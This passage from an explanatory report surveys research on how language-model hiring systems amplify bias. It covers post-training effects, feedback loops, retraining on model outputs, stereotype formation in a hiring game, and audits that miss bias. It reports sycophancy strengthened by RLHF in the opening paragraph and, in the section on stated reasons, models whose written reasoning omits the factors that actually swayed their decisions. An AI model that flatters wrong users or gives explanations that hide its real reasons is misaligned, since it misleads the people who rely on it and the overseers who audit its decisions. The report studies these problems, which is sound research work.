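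Raters don't need to compare such answers directly for this to happen. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training initially strengthens a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong if the starting model's agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than its other answers. By the same reasoning, if a model's recommendations of younger applicants happened to be written in a style that raters liked, training could make the model favour younger applicants even though no rater cared about age.

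### Ten language models before and after post-training

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested how post-training affects hiring decisions. They compared the base and post-trained versions of ten recent open models from different developers. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name to suggest sex and race, and graduation year to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They covered 76 occupations, swapped the order of the applicants to cancel out any effect of position, and ran 121,600 prompts on each version.

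Post-training made the models better at selecting applicants by skills. On average, how well an applicant's skills, job title and degree matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the finished models' choices. This is encouraging, but the match measures how closely a profile resembles the vacancy, not how well the person would do the job.

The base models selected older applicants for callbacks 2.1 percentage points less often than younger applicants with the same profile, and post-training lowered older applicants' callback rate by a further 3.6 points. The rate fell in eight of the ten models, most of all in IBM's Granite 4, which went from no age gap to one of about 10 points. The models may have responded only partly to age, because an earlier graduation year also implies that the applicant took longer to reach the same job title.

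The base version of Google's Gemma 3 called back Black applicants about 7 points less often than white ones, and after post-training the gap almost disappeared. The results for race therefore do not fit the explanation that post-training simply made the models more decisive and so exaggerated every preference they already had. Callbacks for women rose by 1.1 points on average, but about half of that increase came from one model.

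The results don't point to preference collapse either. Bone and colleagues tested versions of one model family, Olmo, from different stages of post-training. The penalty for older applicants rose from about 5 points to 10 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and hardly changed during the preference training that followed. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in selection by skills. The evidence comes from a single family, but it suggests that developers looking for the source of the age bias should start with the example answers.

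Post-training amplified the base models' age bias, in the sense used here. Bone and colleagues did not compare the models with their training data, so the finished models could be more or less biased than the text and examples they learned from.

Post-training also made the models agree more, which matters to people who apply to many employers. Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose that person less than half the time. If the models chose by independent coin flips, about 1% of applicants would be rejected by nine or more of them. If all ten always agreed, about half would be. The share of applicants systemically excluded was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained models.

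Most of this increase came from greater agreement about skills and other qualities unrelated to sex, race or age. Because of the age bias, older applicants bore more of it. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Each applicant faced only one rival, so "excluded" means that nearly all the models preferred that rival. Someone who loses to one strong rival might still beat most of the others in a real pool of applicants.

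## How use and retraining amplify bias

Training a model on past decisions can widen a gap between groups, and the gap can widen again if the model's own decisions become examples for the next model. The vendor pymetrics, for instance, trains each client's model on people who already do the job. After a client has hired through pymetrics for a few years, some of those people will have the job because an earlier model recommended them. If that model accidentally undervalued a group, few of the group's members will be among the new positive examples.

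### Two districts with equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple mathematical model of a feedback loop. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In the model, one officer visits one of two districts, A or B, each day. Each district's chance of a visit is proportional to its recorded incidents, so with three records in A and one in B, the officer has a 75% chance of going to A. If the officer comes across a crime, it goes on that district's record, but nobody records anything in the other district.

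Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn contains a red ball for each incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. The officer draws a ball to choose the district, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour after finding a crime there.

Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district, and each district starts with one record. Days without a discovery change nothing, so this example run lists only the days on which the officer found a crime:

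| Discovery | Records before (A, B) | Chance that it happens in A | Where it happened | Records after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | A | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 75% | B | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 60% | A | 4, 2 |
| 5 | 4, 2 | 67% | A | 5, 2 |

The officer now goes to A on 71% of days, although the districts have the same amount of crime. The first discovery was just as likely to be in B, and the officer would then have been more likely to go there.

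With one starting record in each district, every split of the first ten discoveries is equally likely, so the chance that all ten happen in one district is 2 in 11, or 18%. If the officer had chosen the district by tossing a fair coin each morning, the chance would be 0.2%. In the long run, each district's share of patrols settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records. Here, all shares are equally likely, so the chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols is 50%. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because the data reflect where the patrols went.

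With 60 starting records in A and 40 in B, A's long-run share averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. On average, the loop reproduces the old skew even though the districts are equal, but a particular run may amplify or dampen it.

If the districts do differ, even slightly, the loop exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B will eventually get all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. In this model, B's records grow roughly in proportion to A's raised to the power of 1.1. If both start with 100 records, B typically has two-thirds of the patrols only after about 300,000 discoveries of crime.

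Larger differences between districts have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations using an urn model in which old records gradually disappeared, based on police records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. One district had 3.69 drug incidents a day and another had 2.82, so the busier one should have received 57% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100%.

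Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the feedback loop. If reported crimes and crimes discovered on patrol count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they do not.

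### Correcting the records

The correction discounts incidents from places the officer visits often. Suppose the officer visits A on 80% of days and B on 20%, and finds crime on 10% of visits to either. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds 80 incidents in A and 20 in B. The software then keeps each incident with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of visits. It keeps 20% of the incidents in A and 80% of those in B, which is 16 from each. The records for the two districts now grow equally fast, and the original skew gradually fades.

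Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols has a similar effect, since 80/0.8 and 20/0.2 are both 100. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. The share of patrols fluctuated around the correct value with the correction, but varied wildly from run to run without it. The correction changes only the records fed into the program, so it would work even if nobody understood how the program made its predictions.

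An employer has the same problem as the officer, because it sees only how the people it hires perform. It could give more weight to people who had little chance of being hired. If it hires one in ten applicants with a career break and one in two of the others, each hire with a break would count five times as much. But if it never hires anyone with a career break, there is nobody to give extra weight to. To find out whether the model is wrong about low-scoring applicants, the employer has to hire some of them.

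### Retraining on a model's own outputs

A model can also supply the labels for its successor. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe a program that suggests tags for photos. Some users accept the tags and post the photos online, where the developer later collects them as training data. If the program tags female doctors as nurses, the next version will train on those mistakes. Google researchers had a similar worry about machine translation and began to watermark their model's output.

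Taori and Hashimoto proved that this kind of amplification can stay bounded however often a developer retrains. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the latest model labels *k*. The developer adds all of them to the existing data and trains a new model on the whole set. If each model's bias differs from the bias in its training data by at most *δ*, then it differs from the bias in the original human labels by at most *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

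The formula follows from the worst case, in which every round of training adds the full *δ*. Let *B* be the extra bias in the data once it has stopped growing. A model trained on these data has an extra bias of *B* + *δ*, which affects only the share of new labels that the model supplies, *k*/(*m* + *k*). The data stop changing when the new examples are as biased as the old ones:

*B* = (*B* + *δ*) × *k*/(*m* + *k*)

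This gives *B* = *δk*/*m*, so the model's extra bias is *δk*/*m* + *δ*, or *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

Suppose managers' labels favour men by 10 percentage points and training adds at most 2 points:

| Share of new labels that come from the model | Largest possible gap in the model's outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 points |
| 50% | 14 points |
| 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 30 points |

At 99%, the formula allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it sets no limit. An employer that retrains only on its model's recommendations has no guarantee either, because *m* is zero. The theorem also assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same and that people keep labelling as they did before the model was introduced.

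A model that always gives the most likely answer can have a large *δ*. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of pictures of female health workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, in which nobody can tell the nurses from the doctors. Such a model would label every new picture "nurse". If it labelled as many new pictures as the original set contained, and these were added to the data, the share labelled "nurse" would rise from 67% to 83%. Labels drawn at random in the original proportions would keep it at about 67%.

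The experiments on research datasets broadly fit this account. In a simple image-sorting task, feedback was stable, and retraining made the models more accurate but also more biased. Feedback greatly increased gender bias in a system that labels what people in pictures are doing, where the initial *δ* was large. Language models became more toxic and repetitive, but much less so if they drew words at random.

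*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, meaning text written by models. The experiments used the Bias in Bios dataset. Gaps between demographic groups grew even when the models got better at predicting text, and grew most when models trained repeatedly on their own output. Researchers already knew that such training can eventually ruin a model's general quality, but the bias appeared substantially earlier. A 2024 paper by Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, cited in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), also concluded that training on synthetic data amplifies bias.

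### A hiring game with four invented groups

A language model can develop a new bias during use, without retraining, if its input includes the results of its earlier decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues showed this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), using a game that psychologists had designed to study stereotypes in people.

The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on hiring for 20 jobs, from doctor to janitor. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks an applicant and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

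*AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese commentary, retells the paper's illustration of how a stereotype forms. A model hires an Aima as a teacher, and the hire fails. It then hires an Aima to collect garbage, on the guess that Aima may be better suited to manual work. That hire succeeds, and the model generalizes from it to Aima as a group. When the city next needs a doctor, the model picks a Reku.

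Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four classes by the warmth and competence people associate with them, and measured how unevenly each group was spread over the classes. Their stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups' distributions, in bits. It is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if every group's hires are split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group works in only one.

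| Who made the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment has a nonzero score because 40 hires never spread out perfectly. The figure for people comes from 200 players, and each model played 30 times with each type of prompt. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strictly than older and smaller ones from the same family. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that better models "draw more precise inferences about past outcomes". All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

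The bias was newly formed, and its direction depended mostly on early luck. The groups ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, about as unpredictably as when people played. When Wu and colleagues asked for a single hire with no history, the models showed almost no preference for putting particular groups in particular kinds of job. When the researchers used real racial groups and jobs associated with stereotypes about them, the two models they tested still sorted the groups strictly, but in much the same way each time, which suggests that they were relying on associations from training.

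### Too little exploration

Wu and colleagues attribute the sorting to a lack of exploration. A player can exploit a choice that has worked before, or explore another to see whether it works just as well. A player who hires a Tufa as a doctor and succeeds has little reason to try a Weki next time, so never learns that a Weki would have done equally well.

The models' choices did not lower their expected score, however, because everyone succeeds 90% of the time and any way of choosing produces 36 successful hires out of 40 on average. The score does not include the harm to groups that rarely get a chance at some of the jobs.

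In another version, the groups did differ. Each had a 90% success rate at its best class of job and 75% at its worst. After 40 rounds, the two models tested named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and extending the game to 80 rounds made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems. With 16 combinations of group and job class, even a player who explored evenly would see each one only two or three times in 40 rounds and five times in 80, which is far too few to tell 90% from 75% reliably.

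Failure made the models explore more. When Wu and colleagues lowered everyone's success rate to 10%, the index fell, especially when the models reasoned in writing. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 without written reasoning and 0.31 with it. The improvement was smaller under more realistic conditions, where success rates varied by job between 6% and 87%. GPT-4o, which had come close to random assignment at the 10% rate, scored 0.82 without written reasoning and 0.60 with it.

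The obvious remedies did little in the original game. Having the models reason in writing usually lowered the index only slightly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, helped some of them.

Rewarding variety worked much better. Wu and colleagues offered an extra point for the first hire from a group in a class of jobs, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The bonus for a group's first hire equaled the one point earned for a successful hire. Nearly all the models then sorted the groups less than random assignment did, and less than people who were offered the same bonus. Google's Gemini remained biased. The researchers warn that the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires where groups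 differ.

More information about the applicants also lowered the index. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. This is somewhat reassuring for hiring, since a CV contains much more information than a group label. But even with the extra information, Gemini and Claude had relatively high scores of around 0.7.

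Models can also form stereotypes about each other. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace of identical language-model agents, identified only by numbers, that each had an 80% chance of success at every task. The agents still came to associate one another with particular kinds of work. An index of this effect averaged about 0.7 when tasks were assigned at random and 0.9 when another agent, acting as the boss, assigned them based on past results. These stereotypes were about individual agents, not groups, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about bias by sex or race.

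### When people learn from the model

Employers often use a model to advise managers, who make the final decision. The managers may pick up the model's bias, so the loop may continue even though the labels for the next model come from people.

In a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot found that interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased, significantly more so than interacting with other people did. The researchers give two reasons: AI systems tend to amplify the biases they learn from people, and people see AI systems differently from how they see other people. Participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them. According to The Debrief, a news site, they were less likely to be influenced if the researchers told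 them that the judgements came from another person. Accurate AI systems, by contrast, could improve people's judgement.

Taori and Hashimoto's limit relies on a supply of human labels that the model hasn't affected. Suppose every label comes from a manager, but managers who see the model's scores move halfway from their original bias towards the model's. If training adds 2 points, the model's extra bias *E* settles where *E* = *E*/2 + 2, which is 4 points, the same as if the model had supplied half of the labels. If managers moved 90% of the way, *E* would settle at 20 points. These shares are invented, and the real ones for hiring would have to come from experiments with managers.

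### From experiments to real employers

Glickman and Sharot observed their loop in people, but in experiments rather than at work. The other results come from mathematics, simulations and research datasets. Google's watermarks show that the company took the risk seriously in a product people were using, but they don't show that its translations had already got worse. None of these studies followed a hiring model through several years of use and retraining, so they show that such loops can occur, but not how strong they are at any employer.

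An employer that retrains its hiring model once a year would need a decade to observe ten rounds of the feedback loop, and its jobs and applicants would change for other reasons during that time. If the share of women it hires falls, the loop is only one possible cause. The employer could learn more by hiding the model's scores from a randomly chosen group of managers. If managers who see the scores favour men more than those who don't, the model is influencing the decisions that become training labels. The decisions of managers who never see the scores would also give the next model some training data that the current one has not affected.

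## Biases that ordinary checks miss

People testing a hiring model for bias usually start with something simpler than a randomised experiment on managers. They might compare groups' overall selection rates, check the model's predictions against real outcomes, read the explanations it produces, or just ask it whether it is biased. Researchers have found biased systems that pass each of these checks.

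### Passing overall and failing position by position

Adverse impact, as defined earlier, requires a gap in selection rates that breaks the four-fifths rule and is statistically significant. To test significance, Bommasani and colleagues divide the difference between the rates by its standard error:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined.

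As mentioned in the first section, the vendor pymetrics passes this test overall, with a ratio of 0.90 between Black and white applicants, but fails it in about one position in ten. The company's own researchers had earlier published an overall analysis that raised no concerns. But the 4,197,168 applications in the study were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. An imaginary vendor with the same overall rates but only three positions shows how both results can be true:

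| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 140 of 200 (70%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.64 |
| Clerk | 110 of 200 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.00 |
| Driver | 100 of 200 (50%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 0.87 |
| All three | 350 of 600 (58.3%) | 315 of 600 (52.5%) | 0.90 |

The analyst model fails, with a *z* of about 5 against a threshold of 1.96. In the total, the clerk model dilutes the gap and the driver model cancels part of it.

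Bommasani and colleagues had enough data on race to test 772 of the real positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, and 136 (17.6%) failed. With so many tests, a few positions would fail by chance even if every model were fair. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions at or below 5%. That left 82 positions (the 10.6% reported earlier), about four of which might be false alarms.

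These positions received a disproportionately large share of the applications from Black applicants, 39,986 or 25.9%. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of those applications would have passed. The average gap in these positions was therefore about 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points between Black and white applicants overall. Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of their applications.

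Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. For computer and mathematical jobs as a whole, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although one in six of the positions tested showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational category in which a group's overall ratio fell below the threshold.

All this happened at pymetrics, a vendor that tries to remove bias during training. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that a model can meet this constraint for the people in its training data but not for the people who actually apply. Bommasani and colleagues can't confirm this because they could not observe how pymetrics developed its models.

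They expect their figures to be too low, because most applicants did not report their race and many positions had too few applicants who did. They also could not test whether the scores predict job performance, so they can't tell whether an employer could justify these gaps, or whether a different model would have worked as well for the employer with smaller gaps.

Regulators, like vendors, can make the mistake of merging data from different positions. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but the worked example in its official guidance appears to combine positions and even employers, and pymetrics would pass an audit done this way.

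Selection rates also don't show whether the same people keep getting rejected. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, far more than if the models had decided independently. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to get their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent. By contrast, when other researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

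### Accurate about the wrong thing

A biased model can also pass an accuracy test in every group if the target it predicts is itself skewed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial program that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The program's risk score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race as an input. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

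The program predicted costs well, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with about 26% more chronic illnesses at the threshold for automatic enrolment. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so predicting spending led the program to underestimate their need.

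Suppose a white patient has four chronic illnesses and receives $2,500 of care for each, while a Black patient has five and receives $2,000 of care for each. Each patient's care costs $10,000 in total. If a program predicts $10,000 for both, an auditor who compares its predictions with the bills will find no error. But the program gives the same priority to two people with different needs. A measure of bias amplification that used costs as its baseline would also miss this.

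Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had medical records as well as bills. They calculated that without the disparity, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, up from 17.7%.

If managers underrate women's work, performance reviews can mislead an employer in the same way. Checking a model against next year's reviews would then only confirm its predictions. To find the bias, the employer would need another measure of performance, such as work samples that assessors mark without knowing who produced them.

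### When the stated reasons omit the cause

Language models can explain their decisions, so a reviewer might hope to catch an improper reason by reading the explanations. Earlier experiments on whether written reasoning is faithful mostly involved planting a hint and checking whether the model disclosed it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues instead searched for influences that nobody had planted.

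They call such an influence an unverbalised bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model's reasoning rarely cites it as a justification. To test a factor, they make two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. The factor must meet two conditions:

- Among the pairs in which the model accepts only one version, it accepts one kind of version significantly more often than the other.
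- The reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of those pairs. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application does not.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 CVs twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. It accepts only the woman's version in 45 pairs and only the man's in 15, and makes the same decision on both versions in the rest. The effect is (45 − 15)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of women. McNemar's test uses only the 60 pairs with different decisions and gives a test statistic of (45 − 15)²/(45 + 15) = 15. If the model were equally likely to favour either version, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 9,000 tests. If the model's reasoning mentions the applicant's sex in only 6 of the 60 pairs, the bias is unverbalised.

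The method needs no list of suspected biases and no access to the model's internals:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads those 30 applications and suggests factors that might influence a decision. It does not see the answers of the model under test.
3. Language models then write the paired versions and discard factors whose versions differ in other ways as well. This step removed 42% of the candidate factors.
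4. The model under test judges the original applications, and the researchers drop any factor that its reasoning cites in more than 30% of them.
5. The model judges the paired versions in growing batches. The researchers stop testing a factor once the evidence is strong enough or a significant result has become very unlikely.

The more factors they test, the stronger the evidence they require for each, so that the whole search has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

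Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students to university. In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

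In hiring, the typical effect was 3 to 5 points. Five of the seven models had an unverbalised bias towards women, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. In the loan task, some models preferred applications that showed good English or a formal tone. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, every unverbalised gender bias in the three tasks favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group.

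Biases of this size could also pass the four-fifths rule. A model that interviews 50% of women and 46% of men has a ratio of 0.92. If it interviewed 10% of women and 6% of men, the gap would still be 4 points, but the ratio would be 0.6. The rule is therefore most likely to miss such a bias when a large share of applicants is selected.

The evidence that these influences exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact size. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The hiring task used only a software engineering vacancy, so the direction of the effects may differ for other jobs. Some factors may also be legitimate, such as good English for a job that involves writing. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively and leave users of the method to judge whether a factor is legitimate.

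One test of how much the method misses used a model instructed to follow 40 particular biases without mentioning them. The method detected 34. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't cover biases that the language model in the second step would never suggest.

Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning was unusually explicit about demographic factors. It cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the admissions task, it sometimes cited an applicant's background as a benefit for diversity, while in the loan task it described such details as irrelevant. Its stated reasons would reveal more than GPT-4.1's, though a model can describe a factor as irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

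### Asking the model directly

The easiest way to check a language model for bias is to ask whether it agrees with a stereotype. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that a reassuring answer is poor evidence of how a model will choose. They studied eight models that developers had trained to follow human values and that could do well on tests that ask about bias openly.

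The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with social groups. Response times would mean little for a language model, so they had the models assign words to groups, such as by attaching a man's or a woman's name to each word in a list. A second test asked the models to make decisions about two people at once, because research on humans suggests that comparisons reveal more bias than separate ratings. Across race, gender, religion and health, the models showed widespread stereotypes that mirrored those in society, including links between men and science and between race and criminality.

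Suppose a manager asks a model whether Ben could lead a project and then whether Julia could. It answers "yes" both times, but when asked to divide two roles between them, it makes Ben the leader and Julia the note-taker. If it does the same with most other pairs of equally qualified men and women, it has a bias that the separate questions could not reveal.

But a forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. A model that rates Ben only slightly higher for suitability may still choose him every time, just as always picking the likeliest answer turns a 60/40 split into 100/0. The results show that the associations can affect choices, but not how much they would change scores in a screening system that assesses one CV at a time. The eight models also date from 2024 or earlier.

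These stereotypes could coexist with the preference for women that Arcuschin and colleagues found. A model could invite more women to interview for one job and still assign men and women to stereotypical roles when it has to divide several jobs between them. Researchers have to vary the job to see whether that changes the direction of a bias.

### Opposite gaps that cancel out

A team at Bocconi University in Milan ran experiments covering 98 occupations for *Automating inequality?*, which the journal PNAS published in November 2026. Elass (2024) had registered the plan for the experiments in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The plan was to have language models write and screen CVs after being told that the applicant was a woman, told that the applicant was a man, or told nothing about the applicant's sex.

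The final study used six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write 35,280 résumés, or 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gap between men's and women's scores was close to zero.

The average hid gaps in opposite directions. According to Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In SMC España's collection of expert reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School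 thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. Depending on the mix of jobs it covered, a study could find a bias against women, a bias against men or none.

A cutoff can turn a 2.7% difference in scores into a larger difference in who passes. In a simulation of the first round of screening, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass in the most male-dominated occupations. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the men pass, women's scores need to average only 0.12 standard deviations lower to produce that gap. The pass rates would then be 50% and 45.2%, a ratio of 0.90. A 4.8-point gap breaks the four-fifths rule only if fewer than 24% of men pass, so an audit that relied on this rule alone could miss the gap even if it checked each occupation separately.

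Part of the bias was in the résumés themselves. When the models wrote for women, they more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness and a willingness to take on extra tasks, qualities that seldom lead to promotion. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a separate program could tell from the wording whether a résumé was for a woman or a man 81% of the time. Hiding names from the screening model would therefore still leave many clues to sex, at least in résumés that a language model wrote. As Bot Mutiny points out, the 81% figure does not show how easily an employer could guess the sex of real applicants from résumés they wrote themselves.

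The scores also shifted when the researchers changed only the stated sex on an otherwise identical résumé. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged twice, first by the wording one model produced for her and then by another model's response to her sex. An audit of only the screening model would miss the first disadvantage.

When given an applicant's sex, the models also recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women than for men with comparable details, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with a particularly large pay gap, the difference could reach about $186. A woman who uses a model to decide what salary to ask for can't notice this, because she never sees what it would have suggested to a man. The result depended partly on how the researchers indicated sex. When they used only names, five of the six models still suggested less for women in the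 occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 suggested more.

These gaps follow the pattern of the labour market, but that does not show that the models amplified it. Carrasco Farré notes that the difference in suggested pay is far smaller than the real gender pay gap. By that measure, the models reduced the bias, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the real gap also reflects differences in experience and hours. The news accounts include no comparison with the models' training text.

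All the experiments were in English and used the US labour market as their reference, and none followed real applicants. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), economists at the University of Guanajuato in Mexico, studied CV screening with synthetic data and also conclude that fairness has to be assessed for each specific context.

Simple instructions did not remove the bias. Asking the models to be neutral about gender made almost no difference, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every occupation. More detail about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped, but the bias in scoring remained. Carrasco Farré says many companies rely on simple instructions to correct bias. An employer that asked for neutrality and then checked only the average gap would find almost none and might credit the instruction, even though the average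 gap was close to zero without it.

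## Whether a model must be understood for its bias to be found and removed

Researchers found most of the biases in the previous section by changing inputs or counting outputs, without having to explain how the models worked. This is a reason to separate three claims about bias amplification: that opacity causes it, that opacity hides it, and that opacity makes it harder to correct. Any of them could be true without the others.

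### Readable models amplify too

Opacity, as defined earlier, is a person's lack of knowledge about a model. If a vendor worked out exactly how its hiring model reaches its scores, each applicant's score would stay the same. Opacity therefore can't directly widen a gap between groups. It is more plausible that whatever makes a model hard to understand, such as its size, also makes it amplify bias.

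A model can be easy to understand and still amplify bias. Linear models, whose weights anyone can read, can do so by giving too much weight to many weak clues. So can a model whose only input is the applicant's sex, even though its whole rule may be "accept men". Model size is also a poor guide to bias amplification. In the image experiments by Hall and colleagues, medium-sized networks amplified bias less than either small or very large ones.

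Opacity can still contribute to bias amplification indirectly. A developer who can't see that a network relies on applicants' sex may release it, managers may hire by its scores, and their decisions may become training data for the next model. But opacity contributes in this way only if it hides the bias or prevents its repair.

### Looking for amplification from outside

The case that opacity hides amplification has three premises:

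1. Amplification arises in training, so inspecting the training data does not reveal it.
2. Audits of a model's outputs find only the biases that someone thinks to test.
3. Understanding the model would reveal the others.

An auditor can measure how much a model amplifies a bias without knowing how it reaches its decisions, by comparing the gap between groups in the labels with the gap in the model's decisions. The training data alone isn't enough, because networks trained on the same data can amplify a bias by different amounts depending on the random numbers used in training.

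Understanding a model does not remove the need to compare it with its training data. Suppose engineers establish that a model deducts five points for a career break. The model has amplified the managers' bias if their old ratings, on which it was trained, show a three-point deduction, but reduced it if they show eight. When outsiders can't tell whether a language model has amplified a bias, it is often partly because the developer keeps the training text secret, and understanding the network better would not solve that.

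The comparison is misleading when the labels themselves are biased, as in the US health program that predicted costs. Even then, outside data from medical records revealed the bias without anyone examining the program's internals.

The premise about audits is weaker now that a program can suggest what to test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions for bias by race and sex because they already suspected it. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their automated search on résumés from that work and found both biases without naming either in advance.

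*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that looks for natural-sounding prompts that lead image generators to produce pictures skewed towards one group. The program found leftover bias even in models that had already been debiased. Researchers still have to choose which attribute to test, such as sex.

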